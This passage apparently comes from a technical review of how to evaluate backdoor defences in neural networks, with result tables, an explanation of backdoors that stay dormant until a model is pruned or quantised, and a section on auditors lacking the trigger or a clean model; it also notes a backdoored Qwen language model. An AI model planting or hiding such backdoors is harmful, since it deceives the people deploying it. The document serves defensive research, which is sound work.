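| CIFAR-100, Input-aware, D3 | 0.05 | +0.72 | 11.13 | 25.00 |
| CIFAR-100, BadNets, ANP | 5.73 | −1.91 | 12.43 | 52.00 |
| CIFAR-100, WaNet, ANP | 2.27 | +2.20 | 4.32 | 16.67 |
| GTSRB, Input-aware, I-BAU | 0.85 | +0.69 | 6.60 | 25.19 |

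D3 pushes the weights away from those of the backdoored model. Against the Input-aware attack on CIFAR-100, it reduced the ASR almost to zero, but the model stopped correctly classifying a quarter of the images in one class. Gains in other classes slightly raised overall accuracy, which hid this loss.

ANP's 52-point loss was in the attacker's target class, which was the worst-affected class in all three runs. This may partly explain why the trigger stopped working. To check, an evaluator could add a constant to the target class's score until its clean accuracy recovers, then measure the ASR again. If the trigger works again, ANP had mainly made the model less likely to predict that class.

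In 36 of the 48 combinations that Song and colleagues report, however, the target class was not the worst affected in any run. The methods also damaged largely different classes, with a median overlap of 0.22 between the sets of badly affected classes (1 would mean identical sets). Checking the target class alone would therefore miss most of the damage.

The worst of 100 classes will look bad partly by chance. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so one image changes a class's accuracy by one point. Plain fine-tuning of the WaNet model raised overall accuracy by two points but lowered one class's accuracy by nine. Losses of 25 or 52 points are much too large to dismiss as chance, but applying the same purification to a clean model would show how much loss to expect without a backdoor.

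Class-wise accuracy can show whether a drop in ASR came with a drop in accuracy on some classes. It can't show that the backdoor is gone, but unlike most of the other tests, it doesn't require a trigger.

### Backdoors that wake after compression

Owners often compress a model before they use it, either by pruning or by quantisation, which rounds the weights to fewer bits. An attacker can build a backdoor that stays dormant until the model is compressed.

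A toy example shows how this can work. Suppose a trigger's effect is the sum of two weights, and the backdoor fires when the sum reaches 1. With weights of 0.6 and −0.4, the sum is 0.2, so the trigger fails. Rounding the weights to whole numbers gives 1 and 0, and the backdoor fires. Pruning can do the same to weights of 1 and −0.9, because deleting the smaller weight removes what was cancelling the trigger.

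Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, tested three such backdoors in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Before compression, the one designed for pruning had an ASR of 0.40%, about the same as a clean model's. After pruning half the model, it was 99.99%. They applied each defence to the original model, then compressed it and measured the ASR, shown here in percent:

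| Defence | Quantisation backdoor | Quantisation backdoor, trained by distillation | Pruning backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.73 | 99.58 | 99.99 |
| Fine-Pruning | 84.00 | 8.52 | 83.01 |
| I-BAU | 10.24 | 10.33 | 76.17 |
| NAD | 1.12 | 19.70 | 27.34 |
| RNP | 0.54 | 80.49 | 7.56 |
| EFRAP | 0.60 | 0.61 | 99.38 |
| Logit-margin repulsion | 0.47 | 0.14 | 1.54 |

In the distilled version, the attacker trained the model on a clean model's output scores instead of fixed labels. That change alone raised RNP's result from 0.54% to 80.49%. EFRAP, a defence built for quantisation, did nothing against the pruning backdoor, so a defence that works for one kind of compression won't necessarily work for another.

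The team's own method, logit-margin repulsion, did best. It trains the model so that, on clean images of other classes, the target class scores well below the highest-scoring alternative. It then prunes the connections that changed most in the target class's part of the final layer and briefly fine-tunes the model. This is meant to leave a gap too large for either a trigger or compression to close.

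A large gap could reflect suppression as easily as removal, because the trigger may still raise the target class's score, but not enough to change the prediction. The main experiments measure the ASR after compression but not after retuning on poisoned samples, so they can't tell suppression from removal.

Even an ordinary backdoor may behave differently at another precision. In Fu and Gao's 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, before any purification, the exact trigger worked half the time at 16 bits and every time at 4 bits. An evaluator should repeat the ASR test in every format the owner might use, including several pruning rates, since the pruning backdoor activates at rates anywhere between 30% and 90%. A clean model compressed the same way is again the right comparison, because heavy compression itself causes errors.

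### The auditor's problem

Someone who downloads a suspect model has neither the real trigger nor a clean copy. They would need the trigger to measure the ASR, make poisoned samples for retuning or test the backdoor-connected path, and they would need a clean copy to tell whether a model that learns a trigger from five samples is learning unusually fast.

The researchers who developed these tests acknowledge this. Min and colleagues say that access to a clean model may not be practical, and Zhu and colleagues, in their 2026 work on forgetting, call the clean model "inherently unknown". Zhu, Liang and Wu think a defender cannot feasibly optimise the BEC directly.

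An auditor who lacks the attacker's trigger and a clean model for comparison can use substitutes, but they help only a little. The auditor can reconstruct a trigger and use it for retuning, but if the reconstruction is poor, a good result doesn't show how the model would respond to retuning with the real one. The auditor can also plant a second backdoor and test whether purification removes it, but the attacker's backdoor may remain even if the second one is gone. Training a clean copy would provide the comparison model but not the trigger, and anyone with enough data and computing power to train one could use it and discard the suspect model.

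Logit-margin repulsion includes a way to guess the target class without the trigger. It trains the model to misclassify clean images until its accuracy is close to random, then picks the class with the highest average log-probability. Yang, Xu and colleagues report that this found the right class in every backdoored model they tested. But the method returns a class even for a model with no backdoor, so an auditor can use it to find the likely target class only once there is reason to suspect a backdoor.

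Adapters are a partial exception, since a public base model can stand in for the clean copy, but the auditor still lacks the trigger.

An auditor can still check accuracy class by class, compress the model and search it again for triggers, and prefer a purification method that has passed the full re-learning test on known backdoors. That last choice relies on the unknown backdoor resembling those in the benchmark, and on the method working at settings the auditor can choose without knowing the attack. The published results for PAM and BI-BAU, however, used settings matched to each attack.
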